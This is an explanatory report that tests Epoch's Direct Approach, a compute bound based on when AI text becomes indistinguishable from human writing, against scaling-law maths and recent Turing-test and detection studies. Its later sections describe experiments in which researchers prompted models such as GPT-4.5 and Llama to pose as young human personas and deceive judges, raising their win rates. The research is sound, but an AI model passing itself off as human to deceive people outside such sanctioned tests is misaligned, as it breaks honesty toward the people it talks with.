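# Checking Epoch's Indistinguishability-Based Compute Estimates Against Turing Tests and Human Detection of AI Text

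## What is being checked, and why Turing tests bear on it

The Direct Approach is a method for putting an upper limit on the computing power needed to train an advanced AI system. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set it out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* for Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI and is now called Epoch AI. They asked how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing a skilled judge could not tell from a human expert's over a long stretch of text. That amount is an upper limit because a model that can pass for the expert should be at least as capable as the expert, so reaching that level of capability should take no more computation than the imitation does.

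The two authors had no experimental results to test the method against. Since then, researchers have run controlled Turing tests, in which people chat with a hidden partner and judge whether it is human, and detection studies, in which people judge whether passages were written by a human or a machine. Both kinds of study record how often people are right after seeing a limited amount of text, and the Direct Approach yields a prediction about that accuracy.

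### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. The ratio depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text into tokens. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) used the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a standard set of Wikipedia text and found an average of 0.85 words, or 4.5 characters, per token.

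In the first and largest stage of training, the model repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. It receives the beginning of a real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. A good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but no model can favor one name that strongly after "my sister's name is", because hundreds of names would fit. To write new text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

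The score in this exercise is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. It is measured in nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1 nats on that token; at 25% the loss is 1.4, and at 1% it is 4.6. Evidence is also measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by about 2.7.

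Even a perfect model would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable, as in the example of the sister's name. More training can remove the rest, which is called the reducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument depends on the reducible loss because it is also the average gap per token between the model's probabilities and those of human writing. That gap is the average evidence each token gives a judge who knows both sets of probabilities.

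Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb, which Barnett and Besiroglu use, is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs in early 2023 took about 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law. The Direct Approach uses a scaling law from DeepMind, whose researchers fitted it to more than 400 models, according to *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' explainer of the method. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model that DeepMind built to test it.

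### From imitation to competence

Barnett and Besiroglu call their fundamental assumption "indistinguishability implies competence". The reasoning is that if the model made mistakes that an expert does not make, a judge could use them to tell the two apart. A judge with enough text and skill who still cannot tell them apart has therefore found no such mistakes.

They illustrate this with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to reliably tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Hardly any game lasts that long, so within a single game the program passes for a grandmaster, and it presumably plays about as well as one. The program's k-performance is 250, the average amount of output a judge must see to tell model from human at a stated confidence, usually 90%. For language models, it is measured in tokens.

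The method takes indistinguishability from an expert to imply expert competence, but the reverse does not hold. A program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use, and a judge would spot it at once. A developer might therefore reach expert competence long before expert imitation, perhaps with less compute, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed, not an estimate of it. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the report, thought the authors should have made it more obvious that they were forecasting a bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. The authors call the bound soft. The scaling law may fail far outside the range in which DeepMind measured it, and the premise that indistinguishability implies competence is also open to dispute, particularly when the judge is a person who may overlook the errors that matter.

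Epoch AI wanted to bound the compute needed for transformative AI. In the interactive forecast it built on the method, it defines this as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. This definition concerns effects on the world, but a scaling law predicts only loss on text, so the method needs a written task to connect the two. Epoch chose writing scientific papers because its researchers expected that software alone would most likely become transformative by automating science, and they regarded producing papers as the hardest bottleneck in scientific work. In some fields the bottleneck might be elsewhere, such as synthesis in chemistry. Liu similarly treats peer review as the Turing test that an artificial scientist would have to pass.

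The choice of papers also sets a reference length. Epoch took an average of 8.4 pages from a study of 120 million papers and assumed 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, which gives 5,600 tokens. But the forecast's default range for the required k-performance runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which reflects doubt about whether fooling a judge for the length of one paper would be enough.

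Epoch AI turned the bound into a date by combining it with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Because algorithms improve, comparing models from different years requires distinguishing physical from effective FLOP. Physical FLOP are the operations the chips perform, and effective FLOP are the operations the same result would have taken with the algorithms of a reference year, here 2023. If algorithms have since become twice as efficient, a run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

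### Turing's game and its two forms

Judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person goes back to a parlour game. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a version in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them in typed messages. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

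Questions could range over almost any field. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet (which the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the witness gets wrong by 100 after about 30 seconds. Turing explains later that a machine built for the game would make mistakes deliberately, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway. Barnett and Besiroglu's bound has the same one-way logic, and they cite the imitation game as a precedent for their premise.

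Turing's paper also contains a forecast that readers often take for the pass mark. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction is separate from the test's criterion, which is the comparison with the man-woman game. The forecast relates a machine's size, which Turing gave as storage capacity, to the accuracy of a given kind of judge after a given exposure. The Direct Approach relates the same things, with training compute in place of storage.

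Modern experiments usually drop the man and the woman, and the judge only has to identify the human. In the three-party test, the judge talks to one person and one machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with a split screen and a five-minute limit. They report the machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human, so 50% is chance. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, reached 73% when it was instructed to play a specific human character.

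In the two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also described this form. His 1950 paper mentions the game "with the player B omitted" and compares it to an oral examination. Two years later, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury that would judge many times, sometimes facing a man and sometimes a machine. The machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jury. Turing let the jury ask anything and allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

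Two-party and three-party Turing tests support different conclusions. In a two-party test, a trusting judge can call every partner human, so the machine always passes even though the judge has distinguished nothing. The machine's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that real people got from the same judges. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one partner is human and can compare the two directly. Jones and Bergen argue that only the three-party test can show that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, rather than easily mistaken for one. Detection studies often resemble a two-party test without the conversation, because a reader is given a finished passage and labels it.

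### Why the results bear on the method

Liu simplifies the Turing test to make the connection exact. The judge asks no questions and reads a single text one token at a time, keeping a running tally of the odds. In Liu's example, the text begins "my cat is technically". Three successive tokens shift the odds by 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which makes 12 to 1, so a judge who wanted 10 to 1 can stop. In real text the tally goes up and down, but on average it moves by the reducible loss at each token, so a model with half the reducible loss lasts about twice as long before the judge catches it. Training compute therefore predicts loss, and loss predicts how many tokens a model lasts, which is close to what a Turing test measures.

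The judge in that example is an ideal discriminator, who knows the exact probability of every text under both the human and the model distribution. No real judge knows this, so Barnett and Besiroglu use a slowdown factor, which is how many times more tokens a human judge needs than the ideal discriminator. If the ideal discriminator needs 25 chess moves and the slowdown is 10, a human needs 250. They had no measurement of this factor. Epoch AI polled its own staff and got a median estimate of 53, with the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. It calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the forecast, because it lacked reliable data on how fast trained judges work. Barnett and Besiroglu considered experiments on human judges a promising way to narrow the range.

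They also presented testability as an advantage over the main alternative, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which estimates the compute for human-level AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. Models of that type usually offer no intermediate milestones to check. The Direct Approach does, because it assigns a k-performance to every level of compute. Its chart marks the lengths of a tweet, a short blog post, a scientific manuscript and a book, and a five-minute chat falls near the bottom of that scale. A test of that length cannot confirm what happens at 5,600 tokens, but the same curve and slowdown factor are supposed to cover both lengths, so a clear failure of the method at chat length would be evidence against the extrapolation.

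The slowdown factor is a free parameter, so some value of it will fit almost any single test result. The method can be refuted only if one value has to fit several models and several lengths of text, and Barnett and Besiroglu do predict that the factor will be constant. Turing tests are also an imperfect match for the setting they had in mind, in which a trained expert reads the text. Most Turing-test judges are students or paid volunteers, which should make the machine harder to detect, but they can ask questions, which should make it easier. The models in the tests have also been through post-training, which turns a next-token predictor into an assistant and changes how it writes, while the scaling law describes the predictor.

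These difficulties determine the order of the check. The first step must be to predict how many tokens a judge should need for a model of known training compute, because a prediction made after seeing the results could be adjusted to fit them. The next steps are to collect the Turing tests and detection studies, convert their percentages and minutes into nats and tokens, compare the resulting slowdown factors across models of different compute, and only then interpret the results.

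## How a length of text becomes a compute figure

The Direct Approach calculates a k-performance from an amount of training compute. Reversing this calculation gives the amount of compute for a required length of text.

### Loss as evidence

Let p stand for the probabilities with which human writers choose the next token, and q for the probabilities the model gives. The model's average loss on human text then splits into two parts:

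loss = entropy of p + D

The entropy of p is the loss that even a perfect model would have. D, the reducible loss, is the average of ln(p/q) over human text, known formally as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) derives the same split.

A simple example shows why D also measures the evidence a discriminator gains. Suppose that at one point in a sentence, human writers choose "big" and "large" equally often, while the model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The entropy is 0.693 nats and the model's loss is 0.714, so D is about 0.02. When an ideal discriminator reads human text, each "large" favors a human author by 50 to 40, or 0.223 nats, and each "big" favors the model by 60 to 50, or 0.182 nats. Because the two words are equally common in human text, the discriminator gains an average of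 about 0.02 nats per occurrence in favor of a human author, which equals D.

The loss measures average evidence over human text, but a Turing test mostly concerns text from the machine. The average evidence there is the reverse divergence, taken over the model's own output, which training never measures. Liu treats the two divergences as equal, which is reasonable when p and q are close everywhere, but they can differ greatly. If a model puts 1% of its probability on tokens that no human would write at that point, its loss on human text rises by only 0.01 nats, yet a single such token identifies the text as machine-written.

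### How long the ideal discriminator reads

The stopping rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied tests that end as soon as there is enough evidence. The discriminator starts at even odds and stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which is 90% confidence. This corresponds to a tally of plus or minus ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

A discriminator who stops there is right nine times in ten. Averaged over many tests, the total at the stop is therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats in the direction of the truth. Each token contributes D on average, and an identity of Wald's says that the average total equals D times the average number of tokens. So:

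tokens needed = 0.8 × ln 9 / D ≈ 1.76 / D

The longer formula that Barnett and Besiroglu derive reduces to this at even starting odds and 90% confidence. It assumes that the total lands exactly on the boundary, without jumping past it. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.5, which requires about two and a half times as many tokens. Liu uses ln 10 / D, which gives lengths about 31% greater, partly because the bar is slightly higher (10 to 1) but mostly because it leaves out the tests that end at the wrong boundary. A difference of that size doesn't affect anything later in this report.

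Wald's result assumes independent draws, but the tokens of a text depend on one another. To apply the formula to text, Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics are the same wherever a reader starts. Ergodic means that a long enough text samples everything the language contains, so an average along that text equals the average over all texts. Under both assumptions, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that the evidence per token converges to D as the text gets longer. They concede that real language meets neither condition but hope the approximation is still useful. The approximation is strained for a chat. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as having, in effect, only one speech, with every sample a piece of it, whereas a real chat partner has a particular vocabulary and a few favorite subjects.

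The theorem is also about very long texts, whereas an ideal discriminator facing a large 2023 model would stop after about 13 tokens. This mismatch is a limited problem because the expected evidence after any number of tokens is exactly the sum of the divergences at each position, whatever the language's statistical properties. Stationarity is only needed to justify using the same D at every position.

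Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had four openly available or self-trained models predict English text and recorded how the loss per character changed with the amount of preceding text. On web pages the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. When they followed one model through training, its predictions from short contexts came close to their final level early, while its use of long contexts kept improving slowly. A scaling law averages the loss over windows of thousands of tokens, so the D it yields may well differ from the D for the first few lines of a conversation, which is all that most Turing-test judges see. The direction of the error is hard to guess.

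Cao and Vempala (2025) give stronger support for the link between loss and detection. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, they proved that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model whose output no judge of limited size can distinguish from the training text over a window of k tokens. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots, and assumes that training finds the minimum. If a judge can separate the model's continuations from human ones, giving less weight to the continuations that fail its test lowers the loss. So when no such change can lower a model's loss by much, no such judge can separate its continuations from human ones well.

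They also derive an upper limit on any judge's advantage, which is the gap between how often the judge labels machine text "machine" and how often the judge labels human text "machine". Over k tokens, the advantage cannot exceed the square root of kD/2. Accuracy of 90% at even odds requires an advantage of 0.8, so a judge needs at least 1.28/D tokens to reach it. That is not far below Wald's 1.76/D, and it requires neither stationarity nor ergodicity. The limit also addresses much of the concern about direction, because it holds even when the divergence on the model's own text is enormous. In the example with 1% impossible tokens, no judge with a fixed window could reach 90% accuracy in fewer than about 127 tokens. However, the proof assumes that the human and the machine continue the same human-written opening, which a chat does not provide.

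### From the ideal discriminator to a person

For a human judge, the slowdown factor s enters the formula. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move by only 1/s of the available evidence at each token, which stretches the length in proportion:

k-performance ≈ 1.76 × s / D

They offer the attending fraction as an alternative description, in which the judge gives full weight to some of the evidence and misses the rest. A judge who catches a tenth of the evidence has a slowdown of 10. Both descriptions give the same average evidence per token, and they treat the two as interchangeable.

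Missing evidence and underweighting it have slightly different effects once the judge has to decide when to stop. A judge who notices one token in ten, weighs it correctly and stops at odds of 9 to 1 will be right 90% of the time. A judge who notices every token but gives the evidence a tenth of its proper weight, and stops when the odds seem to have reached 9 to 1, has actually gathered odds of 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. This second judge is almost never wrong but needs 2.2 × s / D tokens, a quarter more than the first judge's 1.76 × s / D. The 1.76 formula fits a judge who misses a lot but is well calibrated about the rest, which is what Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed experiment would reward. The difference between the two formulas is small compared with the uncertainty in s.

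Epoch AI's forecast gives s a lognormal distribution based on a poll of its staff, with a median of 53 and an 85th percentile about 30 times the 15th. Liu's rough estimate from one public Turing game was between 5 and 14, so 10 and 53 are sensible values to use in the calculation.

### From compute to divergence

What remains is to find D for a model of known training compute. The Chinchilla law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with

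L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the term with T is the penalty for limited training. E is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the DeepMind researchers say it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If it does, the other two terms together are D.

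Epoch AI's description of its forecast gives A as 306, which looks like a mistake, since the original paper has 406.4. Using the lower value would cut D by about 12% and the compute needed for a given length by more than half.

A developer with a budget of C FLOP can spend it on a bigger model or on more text, subject to C = 6NT. The loss is lowest where a small shift from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/T^β. Solving the two equations gives

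N = G × (C/6)^0.45 and T = (1/G) × (C/6)^0.55

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.34. Put back into the law, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, αβ/(α+β), which is 0.154. Their coefficients are 367 and 446 when the budget is written as C/6. Adding them and absorbing the 6 leaves

D ≈ 1,070 / C^0.154 nats per token

which is also the formula that Liu gives.

The derivation assumes that the developer splits the compute budget optimally between parameters and training tokens. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the scaling law's optimal split is about 160 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens. Many developers prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens, because it costs less to run. This preference has little effect on D. A model a third that size, trained on three times as many tokens, has a D about 6% higher.

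### What the formula predicts

The table gives the predicted length for three compute budgets. For scale, training DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Liu uses a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| Training compute (FLOP) | D (nats per token) | Tokens, ideal discriminator | Tokens, s = 10 | Tokens, s = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 0.26 | 7 | 70 | 360 |
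| 2 × 10^25 | 0.14 | 13 | 130 | 690 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 0.11 | 17 | 170 | 880 |

So a judge with a slowdown of 10 should need about 130 tokens, roughly a hundred words, to become 90% sure about a model on the scale of GPT-4. Liu uses the ln 10 rule and gets 170 tokens for the same case. The judge would need about a page at Epoch's median slowdown.

From the top row to the bottom, compute grows more than 300-fold, while the predicted length grows by a factor of 2.4. Doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute. The relationship between compute and k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu call linear, is a straight line only on their chart, where both axes are logarithmic.

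Since length grows as the 0.154th power of compute, required compute grows as the 6.5th power of length and falls as the 6.5th power of the slowdown factor, s. A tenfold change in either one shifts the required compute by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about three million. To stay indistinguishable for 1,000 tokens, a model needs about 2 × 10^26 FLOP if s is 53, which is only about ten times the GPT-4 figure, and about 10^31 FLOP if s is 10. Moving s from the 15th to the 85th percentile of Epoch's poll alone changes the compute required for any fixed length by 9.5 orders of magnitude.

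The slowdown factor is therefore the most valuable thing to measure. Measuring it to within a factor of two would leave the compute figure uncertain by a factor of 90, which is small compared with a factor of several billion. For the same reason, comparing two models with similar training budgets cannot test the law. The predictions for 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP differ by less than 30%, and differences between groups of judges could easily be larger than that.

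### How far the law stretches

Hoffmann and colleagues ran one of their main experiments at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure in the middle row of the table is more than 6,000 times that. They trained Chinchilla with much more compute than any of the nine budgets, and it beat a model four times its size that had used the same compute, so their advice on how to split a budget between model size and training data still worked at that scale.

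*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed that advice. But the Direct Approach also needs the level of the loss, which is harder to predict than the best split. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the law on DeepMind's own runs. The law described the data well when it was fitted to all the runs. It did worse when it was fitted to the runs that used less compute and then used to predict the rest, and the error grew with the gap in compute. The law may still be adequate for the table, but it is less trustworthy for the much larger amounts of compute that a bound on transformative AI involves.

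The scaling law also depends on the training data. DeepMind trained its models on a mixture of web pages, books, news and some code. Epoch AI acknowledges that the law comes from internet text, while the target is scientific writing. Casual chat is also a poor match for the mixture.

### The 2024 refit

The constants have also changed since the Direct Approach appeared. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart by converting each dot's position and color into model size, compute and loss. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

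DeepMind's constants fit these points poorly. Rounding explains part of the mismatch. The paper prints the data exponent as 0.28, but its source file has 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The rest came from the fitting software, which stopped before reaching the best values, as the original researchers confirmed. The problem was visible even before the refit, because the printed law implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but DeepMind had used 20, a ratio that its other two methods and the refit support.

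The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With them, the same derivation gives D ≈ 2,710 / C^0.178. The row for 2 × 10^25 FLOP changes as follows.

| Constants | D (nats per token) | Tokens, ideal discriminator | Tokens, s = 10 | Tokens, s = 53 | Compute to double the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 13 | 130 | 690 | 90 times |
| Refit | 0.084 | 21 | 210 | 1,100 | 49 times |

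Under the refitted law, every length is about 60% longer for the same compute, and the old 690 tokens requires about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the previous figure. The change in exponent matters more at greater lengths, because a tenfold longer text now requires 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 6.5.

In their online summary, Besiroglu and colleagues list Epoch's upper bound on compute among the results that relied on the old values and may need revision. Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a notebook Epoch had published with the method, and the forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier. The group warned that the notebook differs from Epoch's interactive forecast, so only the direction of the change applies to that forecast.

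At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the refit gives a smaller D than the original law even though it predicts a higher total loss, 1.90 nats against 1.83. This is because it assigns more of the loss to E and less to the model's shortcomings. Under the refit, the model is therefore a slightly worse predictor but harder to tell from a human. That split of the loss comes from curve fitting and is not directly observed.

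### Whether the constant is the entropy of human text

Probably the most serious objection to the derivation is that E may not equal the entropy of human writing. E is the loss that one family of models, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach with unlimited size and data. A different architecture or a longer context window might approach a different limit. Part of what the formula counts as human unpredictability would then be error that more size and data could not remove from these models.

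With enough data and context, a sufficiently flexible family of models should in the limit converge on the true probabilities, and E would then equal the entropy. But the Direct Approach needs an accurate value of E, because D is the small difference between two larger numbers, the loss and E. For Chinchilla, the original law gives a loss of 1.94 nats, of which only 0.25 is reducible. The refit changed E by 0.13, nearly as much as the whole of D at 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the original law. The refit's standard error on E is 0.03, more than a third of the D it gives at that scale.

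Independent estimates of the entropy of English do not settle the value of E. Liu converted E to 0.54 bits per character and compared it with results from compression contests and from experiments in which people guess the next letter, most of which cluster around 0.8. The entropy of Chinchilla's text can't be that high, because 0.8 bits per character would be about 2.5 nats per token, more than Chinchilla's total loss, and a model's loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text it predicts. Most of the other figures are upper bounds, measured on different texts, and Liu notes that much depends on how well the tokenizer suits the data.

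More recent work points to a lower irreducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models on web text from August 2026 and used a value of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. At Liu's 4.5 characters per token, the range is about 0.33 nats per token wide, more than twice the D of 0.14 that the table needs.

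The form of the law is uncertain, as well as its constants. Scheibner and colleagues saw no plateau in web text, which is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character keeps falling toward zero as the context grows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes, more mildly, that the entropy falls as a power of context length toward some limit. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted a formula called Farseer, which puts the irreducible loss close to zero, much lower than the Chinchilla formula does. It argues that in any finite collection, a long enough passage occurs only once, so the next token is fully determined. Of the three accounts, this seems the weakest guide to Turing tests, because it describes a collection of existing files, while a judge reads new text from a person who could have continued in many ways.

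If the true entropy is below E, the real divergence is D plus the gap between E and the true entropy, and more compute does not shrink that gap. With a gap of 0.05 nats per token, which is well within the disagreement above, an ideal discriminator would need at most about 35 tokens on average to succeed, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need at most about 1,900. Beyond that length, no amount of training compute would make the model pass, though the formula gives a large but finite FLOP figure. If the true entropy is above E, the formula overestimates the compute needed.

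## What controlled Turing tests found

Under the original scaling law, a judge should need about 130 tokens to identify a model on the scale of GPT-4 with 90% confidence if the slowdown factor is 10, and about 690 if it is 53. Checking this prediction against a Turing test requires knowing how much of the machine's text the judges read and how often they were right. Researchers have recorded the judges' accuracy carefully, but the amount of text they read only loosely.

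The results vary widely. Judges in a New Zealand laboratory identified GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of games, while paid online judges identified GPT-4.5 in only 24%. Much of this spread comes from the instructions researchers gave the models. Changing only the instructions doubled the share of judges that GPT-4.5 fooled.

### Two-party tests

The largest experiment was "Human or Not?", an online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model instructed to play a specific human character. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time against bots, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) report 73% accuracy with human partners and describe weaknesses in the design. Each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, which ruled out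 difficult questions. Both players were judging, so they spent some of their two minutes proving that they were human. The game also had no weak chatbot for comparison, so it couldn't rule out that some errors came from players who weren't trying.

Jones and Bergen, both at the University of California San Diego, designed their own public test to avoid these problems. One player questioned the other for up to five minutes, with messages limited to 300 characters. The researchers recruited players through social media and analyzed 4,730 games. They tested 45 combinations of a model (GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5), a prompt and a temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. The website gave more games to the combinations that were doing well. The researchers also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, as a weak opponent.

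GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Judges took it for a human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and in 49.7% of the 855 games with the best. They judged real people to be human in 66% of games, ELIZA in 22%, and GPT-3.5 in at most 20%. When GPT-4 used a prompt that Jannai and colleagues published, judges took it for a human in only 21% of games.

The best prompt described a young, sassy person who types quickly in lowercase, makes spelling mistakes, knows little and never writes a full sentence when a word or two will do. Small changes lowered its score. A version that asked for fewer mistakes scored 35%, and the original prompt at a lower temperature scored 30%. The Direct Approach assumes that tokens are drawn from the model's own probabilities, which happens at a temperature of 1, while lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens. But temperature had no consistent effect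 across prompts, since one of two others scored almost the same at both settings and the other did best at a middle setting.

In the public test, some human players pretended to be machines for fun, which lowered the human score. Judges also leaned toward answering "AI", perhaps because they suspected few other people were online.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a stricter version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data, and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After exclusions, 402 of them served as judges, each playing one five-minute game. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both used an adapted version of the best earlier prompt.

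Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of about 100 games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass for GPT-4 because its score did not differ significantly from 50%. For the Direct Approach, the comparison with people matters more. The 13-point gap between people and GPT-4 is unlikely to be chance, so the judges could tell them apart to some degree. If half the games had been with people and half with GPT-4, the judges would have been right about 57% of the time.

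GPT-3.5's score of 50% was surprising because it had passed for human in only 14% of 28 games in the public test, with nearly the same prompt. Inexperienced judges can't fully explain the difference, since its score in the public test was about as low among people playing their first game. Different judges, a newer version of the model or the edits to the prompt could each be responsible. A single model's score can therefore change by 36 points between two seemingly similar tests.

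In a later version of the 2024 paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a replication with undergraduates and gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. The students judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people to be human in 71%, so there was no sign that they could tell the two apart.

### Early three-party tests

Language models clearly failed their first three-party tests. The most detailed account is *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the researchers seated each judge in front of two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. They excluded computer science and philosophy students from this game because Turing had said that the judges should not be experts on machines.

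Judges had no time limit. They stopped when they had made up their minds, as the ideal discriminator does in Wald's test, and then labeled each laptop "COMPUTER" or "HUMAN". Half of them took more than 12 minutes. Of the 37 judges, 36 were right.

For comparison, Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Those judges took about twice as long but identified the man in only 16 of 37 games, which is no better than guessing, so long conversations alone did not make judges accurate. Within each kind of game, duration also had no significant effect on accuracy.

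A poor prompt probably helped the judges. It told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors and leaving out punctuation, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The prompt also told it to pause before each answer to imitate thinking and typing. A language model only produces text, so it cannot pause by itself, and the paper describes no delay in the software. If the replies arrived within seconds, a judge could have identified the machine by its speed alone. Jones and Bergen avoided this clue in their tests by delaying the model's messages according to their length.

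Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Jones and Bergen cite it and the Canterbury study for detection rates above 90% in three-party tests of older models.

### GPT-4.5 and Llama in the five-minute test

Jones and Bergen (2025) then reported a three-party test of newer models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a preprint they expanded into their 2026 journal article. They tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. They chose the two main models and the persona prompt after trying seven models and five prompts, so the results show roughly the best performance they could find.

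They ran the experiment twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and then with 158 Prolific workers, whose average age was 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, with no feedback between rounds. A typical game lasted 4.2 of the five minutes allowed and included 8 messages in each conversation.

Every language model received a prompt stating that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included recent news and details that real participants would know, such as the current class schedule. The persona version added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, this addition raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%, with no change in training compute. GPT-4o, which played only without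 a persona, won 21% of its games, and ELIZA won 23%.

The two groups of judges differed a good deal. The table gives each machine's win rate with both.

| Machine | Students (games) | Prolific workers (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) |
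| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) |

Students identified every machine more reliably than Prolific workers did, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang and the lunch spots on campus. That may explain part of the difference, but the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so they may just have tried harder. The result for Llama with a persona depended on who was judging. Students picked it as the human slightly less often than chance would predict, while Prolific workers picked it clearly more often than they picked the real person.

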